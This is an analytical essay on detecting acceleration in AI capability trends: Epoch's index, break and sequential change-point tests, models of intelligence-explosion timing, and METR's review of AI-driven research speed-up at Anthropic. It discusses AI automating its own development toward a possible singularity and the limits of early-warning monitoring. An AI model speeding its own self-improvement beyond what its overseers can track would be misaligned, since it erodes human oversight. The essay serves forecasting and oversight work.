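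The test's speed came with many false alarms. When the simulated progress was steady, the test still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If there is a one in ten chance that progress has just doubled in speed, and the test never misses a real doubling, then with a 38% false alarm rate an alarm raises that chance only to 23%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the test to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

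Detection in two to three months also seems optimistic for real data. The paper's example has 60 models a year, all scattered around one trend. Epoch's real series had 17 records in four years, or about one every three months, so a test after two to three months would often have had only one new record. Records have come faster since late 2024, about one every seven or eight weeks, but that still gives very few points for estimating a slope. The simulated acceleration also starts on a single day, and Epoch AI notes that a real one might be more gradual.

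On real data, Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year on the original scale. The slope ratio of 1.95 was below their threshold of 2, so the test would not have raised an alarm even with a year and a half of data after the break.

### Predicting scores that the fit has not used

A more demanding test is to hide the latest scores, fit a curve to the rest, and see how well it predicts the hidden ones. A curve that closely fits chance variation in the older scores will usually predict badly. Epoch AI compared eight curves this way in its April 2026 study. In the formulas, y is the score, t is time in years, and the other letters are constants.

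| Curve | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Steady progress |
| Two separate lines | a + bt for each group | Reasoning models have their own level and slope |
| Bent line | a + bt, with at most one change of slope | A break, if BIC justifies it |
| Logarithmic acceleration | a + t(b + c ln t) | The slope rises more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | The slope rises steadily |
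| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | The slope rises at a pace set by p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | The slope rises exponentially |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | The score becomes infinite at t₀ |

For the ECI, Epoch first fitted each curve to scores up to June 2024 and used it to predict the later ones. It then added the next score and repeated this until the data ran out. Epoch judged the curves mainly by their typical error over the following six months, a period it chose in advance.

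Epoch ran the comparison on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several maths benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of machine learning tasks. On the first three, the two separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models.

Epoch also prepared the data in four ways. One filled in the days between records with a straight line, so that frequent releases would not look like faster progress. The broad conclusions held in all four. But on each of the three measures, several other upward-bending curves also predicted well. The study is therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but it doesn't show which growth law that progress followed.

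On WeirdML, a single line predicted best, so there was no sign of acceleration. One possible reason is that models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. Another is that the index has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect and the result fairly weak evidence against a general speed-up.

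But the evidence for a general speed-up is also limited, because the three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and maths. These problems suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up on work that is harder to check.

A simpler worry is that developers tuned their models to well-known benchmarks. Ho and colleagues compared nine benchmarks that AI companies had reported results on with ten that they had not. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, a gap equal to less than three months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large, so tuning is unlikely to explain much of the trend.

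### Why the bend comes before the first reasoning models

The two separate lines also help explain why Epoch's best estimate for the date of the bend is five months before the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Their release falls slightly after the end of the estimate's 90% range.

In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted the two lines to newer data and got slopes of about 6 points a year for ordinary models and 14 for reasoning models. When the first reasoning models came out, their line was already 4.7 points above the other. A bent line can't jump, so it has to steepen early to reach the higher level. Extended backwards, the upper line meets the lower one in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model was available. A sudden jump in September 2024 could therefore make a bent line turn that spring.

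This can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary models sped up too. Their record rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, and then by 10 points in less than 11 months. The early scores are uncertain (GPT-4's 90% range is about 121 to 130), but the difference is large. Epoch cautions that the two kinds of model can't be cleanly separated, since developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer at around the same time. So the speed-up probably had more than one cause, and the exact date of the bend is weak evidence of which cause came first.

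### The curve in AI 2027

Some forecasts depend heavily on which growth law they assume. AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within a few years. One of the forecasts behind it allowed each doubling of METR's time horizon to take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, infinitely many doublings take 40 months in total. The horizon then becomes infinite on the same date whether it starts at one minute or one week.

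The argument for such a curve, as Todd explains it in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that an AI that can plan and correct its own errors well enough for tasks of several weeks should be able to handle tasks of several months too. A reader replied that this isn't true of people, because a junior developer who can build a major feature in a few weeks isn't automatically as good as a senior one at running a project with a million lines of code. The argument is a reason to expect later doublings to be easier, but the figure of 10% doesn't follow from it.

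As a rough check on the figure, the table compares a plain exponential with a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Both pass through METR's estimates for GPT-2 (about 0.04 minutes) and Claude Opus 4.5.

| Model | Date | Measured horizon | Plain exponential | Doublings 10% shorter each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 5.6 minutes | 1.3 minutes |
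| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22 minutes | 50 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |

The exponential is much closer for GPT-4, and the accelerating curve is closer for o1-preview. Measurement error makes it even harder to choose between the two curves, since METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 109 to 1,225 minutes.

The forecasts have since moved far apart. For early December 2026, the exponential gives a horizon of 22 hours, while the accelerating curve, which reaches infinity in January 2028, gives about 395 hours, or ten working weeks. A gap this large would be easy to measure, but METR's tasks don't give valid estimates above 16 hours, so they can no longer settle the dispute.

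### What later scores add

The strongest evidence for the 2024 break comes from scores recorded after Epoch searched for it. The record in Epoch's analysis was 154 in November 2025. At the old slope of 8.3 points a year, the record would reach about 162 in early November 2026, and at the new slope of 15.5 it would reach about 169. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, scored 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* of November 11. Epoch had already chosen its break date, so the search for one can't explain why this score is above the old trend.

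Together with the tests on held-back scores, this makes it well established that the slope changed, at least for tasks that a computer can check. But people recognised the change late. METR pointed out the faster trend in March 2025, nearly a year after the best estimate of when the bend occurred, and Epoch published its comparison of eight curves two years after the bend.

### Whether there was a second break in 2026

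By the spring of 2026, people were already asking whether progress had sped up again. Todd considered Claude Mythos, which seemed to show about six months of progress in only two months on Anthropic's version of the ECI, though outside estimates put it roughly on trend on Epoch's version. Todd thought the most likely explanation was a fluke or an unusually large training run, and suggested checking whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend on the ECI.

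GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, was only 1.6 points above the line that Epoch later fitted, and Claude Fable 5, released in June, was only 0.5 points above it. No model had beaten that record by September 1. The record was then almost 3 points below the line, and the suspected acceleration looked like a false alarm.

The autumn releases reopened the question. For a record-setting model in early November, Epoch's September forecast gave a central value of 168 and a 90% range of about 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 was therefore at the top of the range and about five months ahead of the trend. The speed-up looks larger or smaller depending on where you start:

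| Starting model | Release date | Score | Points per year from then to Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 17 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 19 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 21 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 27 |

Measuring from June gives a rate almost twice the trend of 14 points a year, but partly because the record had fallen behind the trend over the summer.

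The index may also have changed. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, while *The Epoch Brief* reports 169, most likely because Epoch re-estimates the scores as new results arrive. If the same revision added three points to Claude Fable 5.2, its score on the older version would be about 171, well within the forecast range.

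On the other hand, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2 that month. A fluke in one model is less likely when two companies reach the same level, although both scores come from the same index. It is therefore reasonable to suspect a second break, but the public scores don't yet establish one. METR's study of Anthropic's internal data bears on the question more directly.

The answer may also differ between kinds of work. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 170 on maths benchmarks alone but 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. At 14 points a year, the six-point gap between Astra's two scores equals about five months of progress, as much as Claude Fable 5.2's lead over the trend.

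Ordinary office work is an even harder test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

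## How much warning the data can give

Each new release makes it easier to judge a suspected break, such as the one in the autumn of 2026. A rough calculation shows how many releases that judgment should take.

Suppose a new leading model comes out every two months, and chance moves each score by about 3 points. Suppose also that you know the old trend line exactly, and it rises by 15 points a year, close to the recent pace of the ECI. If the slope then doubles, the first new model scores on average 2.5 points above the old line, the second 5 and the third 7.5.

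The best estimate of the extra slope gives more weight to the later scores, because they lie further from the old line. After n releases, its standard error (the typical size of its error) is

3/√(1² + 2² + … + n²)

points per release. After two releases this is 1.34, so an extra slope of 2.5 amounts to 1.9 standard errors. After three releases it is 0.80, and the extra slope amounts to 3.1 standard errors. If you require two standard errors, a common standard of evidence, a doubling should show after three releases, or six months.

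| Rise in slope | Extra points per release | Releases needed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25 | 12 | 24 months |
| 25% | 0.63 | 7 | 14 months |
| 50% | 1.25 | 4 | 8 months |
| 100% | 2.5 | 3 | 6 months |
| 300% | 7.5 | 1 | 2 months |

Luck can shorten or lengthen these delays. If the slope doubles, the chance of reaching two standard errors by the third release is 87%. If it rises by 25%, the chance of reaching two standard errors by the seventh release is 68%. On these assumptions, if the slope doubled at the start of September 2026, the scores should show it clearly by about March 2027.

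### The two-thirds rule

The sum 1² + 2² + … + n² is roughly n³/3. If c is the extra slope per release and σ is the noise, c equals two standard errors when

n ≈ (12σ²/c²)^(1/3)

The delay is therefore proportional to the size of the change raised to the power −2/3, so a change one-eighth as large takes four times as long to show.

You can detect a larger acceleration sooner, but the scores will be further above the old line when you do. This gap at detection is c times n, which grows as the cube root of c. If the change is eight times as large, you detect it in a quarter of the time, with the scores twice as far above the old line.

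Halving the noise shortens the delay by 37%, while doubling the number of releases per year shortens it by only 21%. The rule fits the simulations by Ho and colleagues on the effect of noise, where eight times as much noise made detection take about four times as long. It doesn't fit their finding that the size of the acceleration hardly mattered, possibly because their test used a fixed ratio between the two slopes instead of a fixed number of standard errors.

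### Why real breaks take longer to confirm

The calculation assumed that you know the old line, but you have to estimate it. With 12 earlier releases, or two years of scores, a doubling still shows after three releases, but a 25% rise now takes 15 releases to show, or 30 months instead of 14. With so few earlier scores, a straight line that is slightly steeper throughout can account for much of a small bend.

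A gradual change also takes longer to detect. If the slope doubles over a year instead of overnight, the evidence reaches two standard errors after five releases, or ten months. This assumes that you know the old line and are looking for a change of exactly that shape.

More releases don't reduce errors that the scores share. If a change in the mix of benchmarks adds 3 points to every recent model's score, averaging more of those scores doesn't remove the 3 points.

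The date of a break is also unknown, so you have to search for it. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) explains that the best result from testing many candidate dates follows a different statistical distribution from the result of testing one chosen date. This distribution also differs between a change of slope and a jump in level, so the two tests need different thresholds. Searching for one break also gives the wrong date if there were two. In the paper's example, the slope changes at times 400 and 600, but the search finds a single change at 500. If AI progress sped up in 2024 and again in 2026, fitting a line with one bend could likewise place the bend somewhere in between.

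### Alarms that run continuously

Someone watching for an explosion will probably repeat the test after every release, which raises the chance of a false alarm. If nothing has changed, a single test has about a 2.3% chance of finding a rise of at least two standard errors. With a release every two months for four years, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 42% if the tests were independent. The tests share data, so the true chance is somewhat lower.

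Engineers who monitor machines and factories have the same problem, and they use sequential alarms, which account for the repeated looks. The simplest is the Shewhart chart, which goes off when the latest measurement passes a limit. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) points out that this chart ignores earlier measurements and so is slow to find small changes. A better method, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), keeps a running total of the evidence for a change and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative.

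Suppose you are watching for a sudden jump of 3 points in scores whose noise has a standard deviation of 3 points. For each score, you divide its distance above the old line by 3, subtract one half, and add the result to a running total, which you reset to zero if it goes negative. The amount you add is the logarithm of how much more likely the score is after the jump than before it. If five scores lie 0.6, −1.8, 4.2, 2.7 and 4.8 points above the line, the running total is 0, 0, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.4. With a threshold of 2, the alarm goes off at the fifth score, though none of the five is unusual by itself.

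Lowering the threshold shortens the delay in detecting a change but causes more false alarms. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the average of a noisy series rises after observation 500 by a tenth of the noise, which is too small to see on a chart. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects the change 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have been faster, but it gives a false alarm at observation 112.

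Designers choose the average time to a false alarm rather than the probability of ever having one, because almost any alarm of this kind will eventually go off on a steady series. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) notes that CUSUM's delay in detecting a change is close to the shortest possible when false alarms are very rare.

For a sudden jump in level, the delay grows in proportion to the logarithm of the average time to a false alarm. Making false alarms rarer is cheaper when the slope changes. Cao, Xie and Gebraeel (2015), in *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection*, studied this case for machines that start to wear out, such as aircraft engines. Their result for the best possible delay is about

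(6 ln γ/Δ²)^(1/3)

observations, where γ is the average number of observations before a false alarm and Δ is the change in slope per observation divided by the noise. The power of −2/3 appears again, even though the alarm runs continuously and nobody knows the date of the change. The evidence grows with the cube of the time since the break, so a stricter threshold costs only the cube root of a logarithm.

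In the release example, the formula gives these delays:

| Average time to a false alarm | Delay for a doubling | Delay for a 25% rise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 6.6 months | 17 months |
| 100 years | 7.6 months | 19 months |
| 1,000 years | 8.4 months | 21 months |

Simulations by Cao and colleagues support the power law. The simulations had 100 sensors, ten of which began to drift. When the drift was nine times as steep, the average detection delay fell from 54 observations to 13, a factor of about 4.25, compared with the 4.33 that the power law predicts.

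But the false alarm times in the table are much too optimistic for AI, because they hold only if you know the old trend exactly. If the true slope had always been 16 points a year instead of the assumed 15, the gap would reach two standard errors after 16 releases, or less than three years, and the alarm would go off even though nothing had accelerated. Ho and colleagues simulated a test that had to estimate the old trend, and it gave many false alarms. They suggest that methods from sequential testing might do better.

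Watching several measures together can shorten the delay. With four independent and equally informative indices, it would fall by 37%. AI indices cover many of the same models and similar tasks, so the real gain would be smaller.

Plotting the gain from each release to the next can hide a speed-up in the noise, even though it turns a change of slope into a simple jump. Subtracting one noisy score from another raises the noise from 3 points to 4.2, while a 25% speed-up adds only 0.6 points to each gain. Cao and colleagues warn against this method. When they used it on readings from an engine sensor, a clearly visible trend almost disappeared.

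### When ideas arrive at random

Scores measure progress indirectly. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Xiaoyu Li and colleagues asked how soon an ideal observer could detect an explosion by watching the improvements themselves.

In their model, AI does all the research, and each new idea multiplies capability by a fixed factor. The wait for the next idea is random, and its average length falls as capability rises. The starting rate of one doubling every 4.5 months and the returns parameter r of 1.39 come from Chan and colleagues. Randomness leaves the threshold for a singularity at r = 1 and affects only the date, but it can affect the date a great deal:

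| Gain from each idea | Average wait for the first idea | Average time to the singularity | 90% range | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 days | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | almost zero |
| 10% | 19 days | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 4.5 months | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| Tenfold | 15 months | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

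The date is easier to predict when ideas are small, because good and bad luck average out over hundreds of them. When ideas are large, the date depends mostly on how long the first few take to arrive. If ideas vary in size, the date is less predictable than it would be with equal-sized ideas and the same average date.

The observer then has to decide whether ideas arrive at a constant average rate, which means exponential growth, or at a rate that rises by a fixed percentage with every idea. The observer sees the first n waits, decides once, and must have no more than a 5% chance of error whichever is true.

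Li and colleagues prove that the smallest sufficient n is about 3.2/ℓ^(2/3), where ℓ is the rise in the logarithm of the rate with each idea. This is the same two-thirds law, and it holds for the same reason. After k ideas the logarithm of the rate has risen by kℓ, so the evidence is roughly the sum of the squares of these rises, which grows as ℓ²n³. The formula is accurate for small ideas. For 1% ideas, where ℓ is 0.0039, it gives 129, and the exact answer is 130.

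| Gain from each idea | Ideas needed | Average time until the decision | Average time left | Speed of research by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 1.7 times the starting speed |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 3 times |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 11 times |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months | about 90 times |

The size of the ideas decides whether the warning is useful. With 1% ideas, the observer can decide while most of the time is still left. With doubling-sized ideas, the decision comes after the tenfold speed-up that Chan and colleagues forecast, and the 90% range for the time left is 0.85 to 2.8 months. (The 5% limit matters a little here, because the chance of error was already down to 6.4% after eight ideas.)

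Nobody knows which row is closest to AI research, because the size of an idea is a free parameter that Li and colleagues can't measure directly. Small refinements to training methods suggest a row near the top, while rare advances like reasoning models suggest one further down.

How often companies publish matters less than how uneven progress is. If each idea adds 1% but an outsider learns only the date of each doubling, two doublings would be roughly enough to reach a decision, because each contains about 70 random waits between ideas, whose variations largely average out. That takes about seven months, only slightly longer than someone who sees every idea would need.

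### Why the time left stays uncertain

Even if the observer has decided that an explosion is under way and knows every parameter in the model, the uncertainty in the singularity's date doesn't shrink relative to the time remaining as the singularity gets closer.

After each idea, the rest of the process follows the same pattern as the whole, only faster. If each idea produces one doubling, the average time left is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. That range is 9.7 to 31.9 months when the expected doubling time is 4.5 months, and 2.1 to 7.1 months when it has fallen to one month. The range narrows in months, but its top is always 3.3 times its bottom.

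The forecast date also jumps earlier whenever an idea arrives and drifts later during each wait. In this model, a long wait doesn't mean that the next idea is due soon, so each month without an idea pushes the forecast date a month later.

There is a 5% chance that the time left is less than 2.148 times the expected doubling time, which gives a rule for when to start preparing. A response that takes 12 months and must be ready in time with 95% probability has to start while the expected doubling time is at least 12/2.148, or about 5.6 months.

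In the model, however, the doubling time is already down to 4.5 months on the day AI takes over all the research. A 12-month response that began that day would have a 14% chance of finishing too late. To meet the 95% standard, it would have to start earlier, while people still did some of the research, a period the model doesn't cover. With 1% ideas, the same response could wait until the doubling time was about 3.5 months, because the date is much more predictable.

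Regular ripples in the data wouldn't help much either. In some models of finite-time singularities, including the log-periodic power law that Jin and colleagues fitted to counts of AI systems, ripples come faster and faster as the singularity approaches. The average rate of ideas in Li and colleagues' model has these ripples too, but their height is only about 3 parts in 10¹⁵ if each idea doubles the speed of research, and it reaches 11% only if each idea makes research ten times faster. An observer would also have to know the date of the singularity already to line the ripples up.

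### Why the expected wait is infinite

In reality nobody knows r, and that uncertainty matters more than the randomness of ideas. In the smooth version of the model, the wait is inversely proportional to r − 1, so an r just above 1 means an extremely long wait.

Suppose r − 1 is equally likely to take any small positive value. It is then ten times as likely to lie between 0.01 and 0.1 as between 0.001 and 0.01, but the waits in the higher range are a tenth as long, so both ranges add the same amount to the average wait. There are infinitely many such ranges closer to zero, so the average wait is infinite, even if you know that r is above 1 and a singularity is certain.

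An infinite average doesn't mean that the singularity is probably far away. Li and colleagues took a spread of values for r that matches the interval of 0.73 to 2.09 estimated for one field of AI research. On that spread, r is above 1 with a probability of 74%. If it is, the smooth model gives these figures:

| Wait for the singularity, if r is above 1 | Result |
|---|---|
| Median | 17.3 months |
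| Chance of more than 5 years | 15% |
| Chance of more than 10 years | 7.4% |
| Average | infinite |

For large t, the chance of waiting longer than t falls only in proportion to 1/t, so doubling t halves it. If r were known, the chance would fall exponentially. This slow decline makes the median a better summary than the average, but the median should still be read together with the 26% chance that r is 1 or less, in which case the singularity never comes.

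### How a real observer differs from the ideal one

Most of the assumptions favour the ideal observer, who sees every useful idea as soon as it arrives. In practice, ideas are hard even to count. When OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts on October 6, 2026, it grouped them into 372 families of related results, and a day later it withdrew three of them because of a sign error. All the manuscripts appeared on the same date, regardless of when the model had produced them.

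The ideal observer also knows the starting rate. Li and colleagues suggest, without a proof, that an observer who doesn't know it needs about 1.59 times as many ideas. With 1% ideas, the decision would then come after about nine months, with 7.5 months left, instead of after 6.6 months, with 10 left. Not knowing the size of the acceleration is a harder problem, because rates that rise slowly enough look the same as constant ones over any fixed number of ideas. No such test can guarantee a low error against every possible acceleration, so the observer has to specify the smallest one they want to detect.

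The observer also knows that the explosion begins at the start of the record. The results don't cover an unknown starting date or an alarm that runs after every idea. Cao and colleagues allow for both, but assume that the measurements before the change have a known average. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that past acceleration, even when correctly identified, can't establish that growth will end in a singularity.

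The figures for the time left also depend on the model's assumptions that computing power and data are unlimited and that r never changes. If each idea helped research only after a fixed delay, the model would have no singularity, and so there would be no time left to calculate.

The ideal observer sees only the dates of ideas, so in one respect it is worse off than a real one. Someone inside an AI company can also see how much of the research AI does, how many experiments it runs, and whether people still slow the work down. Such evidence could reveal a strengthening feedback loop before the overall pace of progress has clearly changed. Chan and colleagues note that much of this evidence exists only inside the companies. They suggest that governments consider requiring standard reports on how much research is automated and how fast algorithms are improving. They also acknowledge that nobody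 has yet agreed on a precise, measurable definition of an intelligence explosion.

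## Working out whether AI caused the speed-up

The cause of a bend in a curve can't be determined from the curve alone. Todd added up the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, and found that the total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first months of 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total's growth sped up largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of it.

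Good's feedback loop requires that AI sped up the research, not just that there was a bend. Anthropic is the best-documented case. It published its own analysis in April 2026 and gave METR access to some of its internal data that August.

### The slope ratio for Claude Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company kept from general release, introduced a test based on the slope ratio. Anthropic scores models on its own version of the ECI, which draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. For the test, it selected only the Anthropic models that scored higher than every earlier Anthropic model, then divided the slope of their scores after a chosen break date by the slope before it.

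Anthropic tried three break dates, one for each of the three models before Mythos. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3.

The higher ratio depends heavily on when Mythos was announced, because it was the only new record after Opus 4.6 and came just two months later. If Anthropic had waited another two months to announce Mythos, the later slope would have been about half as steep. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version for six weeks before the announcement, so the model's date is partly a matter of choice.

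Anthropic checked the upward bend in several ways. It removed whole families of benchmarks and groups of models. It recalculated the scores as they would have stood at each earlier release, in case every new model looks like a break when it first appears. It also refitted the index 100 times on random samples of 80% of the benchmarks. The bend remained, but its size varied a lot. Few benchmarks were hard enough to estimate Mythos's score precisely, and Anthropic worried most that a different, equally reasonable set of benchmarks would have made the model look stronger or weaker.

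### Anthropic's four reasons

Anthropic accepted that its progress had bent upward but denied that AI had doubled the pace, a warning threshold in its safety policy. It gave four reasons.

Anthropic's most direct reason for doubting that AI caused the speed-up was that people had made the advances behind Mythos. It interviewed the researchers and concluded that they had worked without significant help from the AI models of the time. It admitted that this was the reason it could least support in public, because the details are secret.

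Another argument was that the slope leading up to Mythos could reflect only help from earlier models, and that Mythos's own effect would show up in its successors. This is correct, but it isn't evidence against AI as the cause of the bend, because the earlier models could have caused it.

Anthropic also had experience of exaggerated claims. In the first weeks of internal use, staff credited Mythos with several major research contributions. When Anthropic followed up, each contribution turned out to be real but smaller than it had seemed, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. (Anthropic checked only the claims that people made, so it could have missed contributions that nobody noticed.)

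The remaining reason was that gains in staff productivity don't turn into equal gains in progress, which needs a closer look below.

Anthropic uses this test to rule out a large AI-driven speed-up, since there can't be one if progress hasn't sped up. It doesn't treat a speed-up on the test as proof that AI caused it. Ruling AI out this way works only if progress would have stayed steady without AI. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be making up for a slowdown, and the line would stay straight.

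### Why the next model was back near the old line

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos. The company's trend through Opus 4.6 rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos was 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, or less than a month ahead.

Opus 4.7 doesn't change the slope ratio, because it scored below Mythos and the method ignores models that don't set a record. Its score is still fairly good evidence that Anthropic's progress hadn't sped up across the board by April, but it is weak evidence about whether Mythos was speeding up Anthropic's work, because Mythos had little time to help build a model that came out nine days later.

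Model size could also explain the speed-up. Leaked material suggested that Mythos belonged to a new class of models, larger than the Opus class. Moving up a class should raise the score once, after which progress continues at the old slope from a higher level. Opus 4.7 would then be near the old trend line because it was a smaller model.

The choice of benchmarks could also have exaggerated the jump, since outside estimates put Mythos roughly on trend on Epoch's version of the index. Chance could explain part of it too, because the jump rests on one model with a wide margin of error. In April nobody outside Anthropic could have told these explanations apart, and each was at least as plausible as a feedback loop.

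### Why productivity gains don't convert one for one

Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos made them, on average (geometric mean), about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. If research really went four times as fast, the loop would already be strong.

There are good reasons to distrust the number. It came from an informal, opt-in poll with about 130 responses. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, asked Anthropic what the poll's question had been and how long people had spent answering it. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a METR trial in early 2025, software developers thought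 AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

Counting code avoids relying on opinions, but it can overstate how much AI has raised output. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half their time and AI hasn't sped up the other half, a Cobb-Douglas formula gives a gain in total output of √8, or about 2.8-fold. If AI also uses 1.8 times as many lines to do the same job, the gain falls to 2.1-fold.

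Even a true fourfold gain in researchers' productivity would produce a smaller gain in the capability index. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so software improves by less than their productivity does. Models also improve through larger training runs, so software accounts for only part of their progress.

Suppose software improvements and larger training runs each provide half of progress, and training runs keep growing at their old rate. If software improves m times as fast as before, overall progress is (1 + m)/2 times as fast. Let m be the productivity gain raised to the power w, where w is the weight of labour in research.

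| Weight of labour (w) | Overall speed-up from a fourfold gain | Gain needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.3 times | 39-fold |
| 0.33 | 1.3 times | 27-fold |
| 0.50 | 1.5 times | 9-fold |
| 0.55 | 1.6 times | 7-fold |

Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take about a 40-fold gain, roughly ten times what its staff reported. That matches a weight near 0.3. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses a weight of 0.55, which lowers the required gain to about sevenfold. Anthropic was probably right that a fourfold gain was not enough, since it falls short in every row of the table, but its claim that a doubling was still far off is much less secure.

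### What METR found inside Anthropic

By August, Anthropic was closer to a twofold speed-up. It wrote in its public risk report that AI had considerably sped up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two.

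METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. That figure is too uncertain to distinguish from 2 in practice. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

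The fullest outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the team saw employee surveys and scores for unreleased models, but did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves or to Anthropic's internal systems.

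METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, using Anthropic's version of the ECI:

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |

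Progress was already fast in the earlier period, because most of it comes after the April 2024 break, which Epoch AI links to reasoning models. This would therefore be a second speed-up.

METR offers two explanations for the drop from 1.9 to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the rise since then look bigger than it was. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's own trend is the better guide. The public evidence doesn't settle which is right, so it is unclear whether the pace of Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled or risen by less than half.

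The internal models do help with the question that Mythos left open. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone fit a single step up at Mythos followed by the old rate of progress. With the unreleased models added, that account no longer works, and the estimated speed-up rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9. (The comparison is fair only if it dates both kinds of model in the same way, since a model can exist inside a company for weeks before its release.)

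The main weakness is that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, it said, the material could help other developers go faster. The removed evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR conceded that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. It also reported that much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations, so even the full data might not have settled the matter.

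METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR also disclosed that companies could deny it access in future if it criticised redactions. These are reasons for a second team to look at the same data, though none of them suggests that the estimate is wrong.

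### How much of it is due to AI

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This counts against larger training runs as the main explanation for the whole period, though they may still explain Mythos.

A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old rate. If AI is responsible for 80% of that, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. Starting from the estimate of 1.4 with all developers included, it would have raised it to only 1.3. (These figures are rough, because the 80% describes the acceleration now and the 1.9 is an average since October 2025.)

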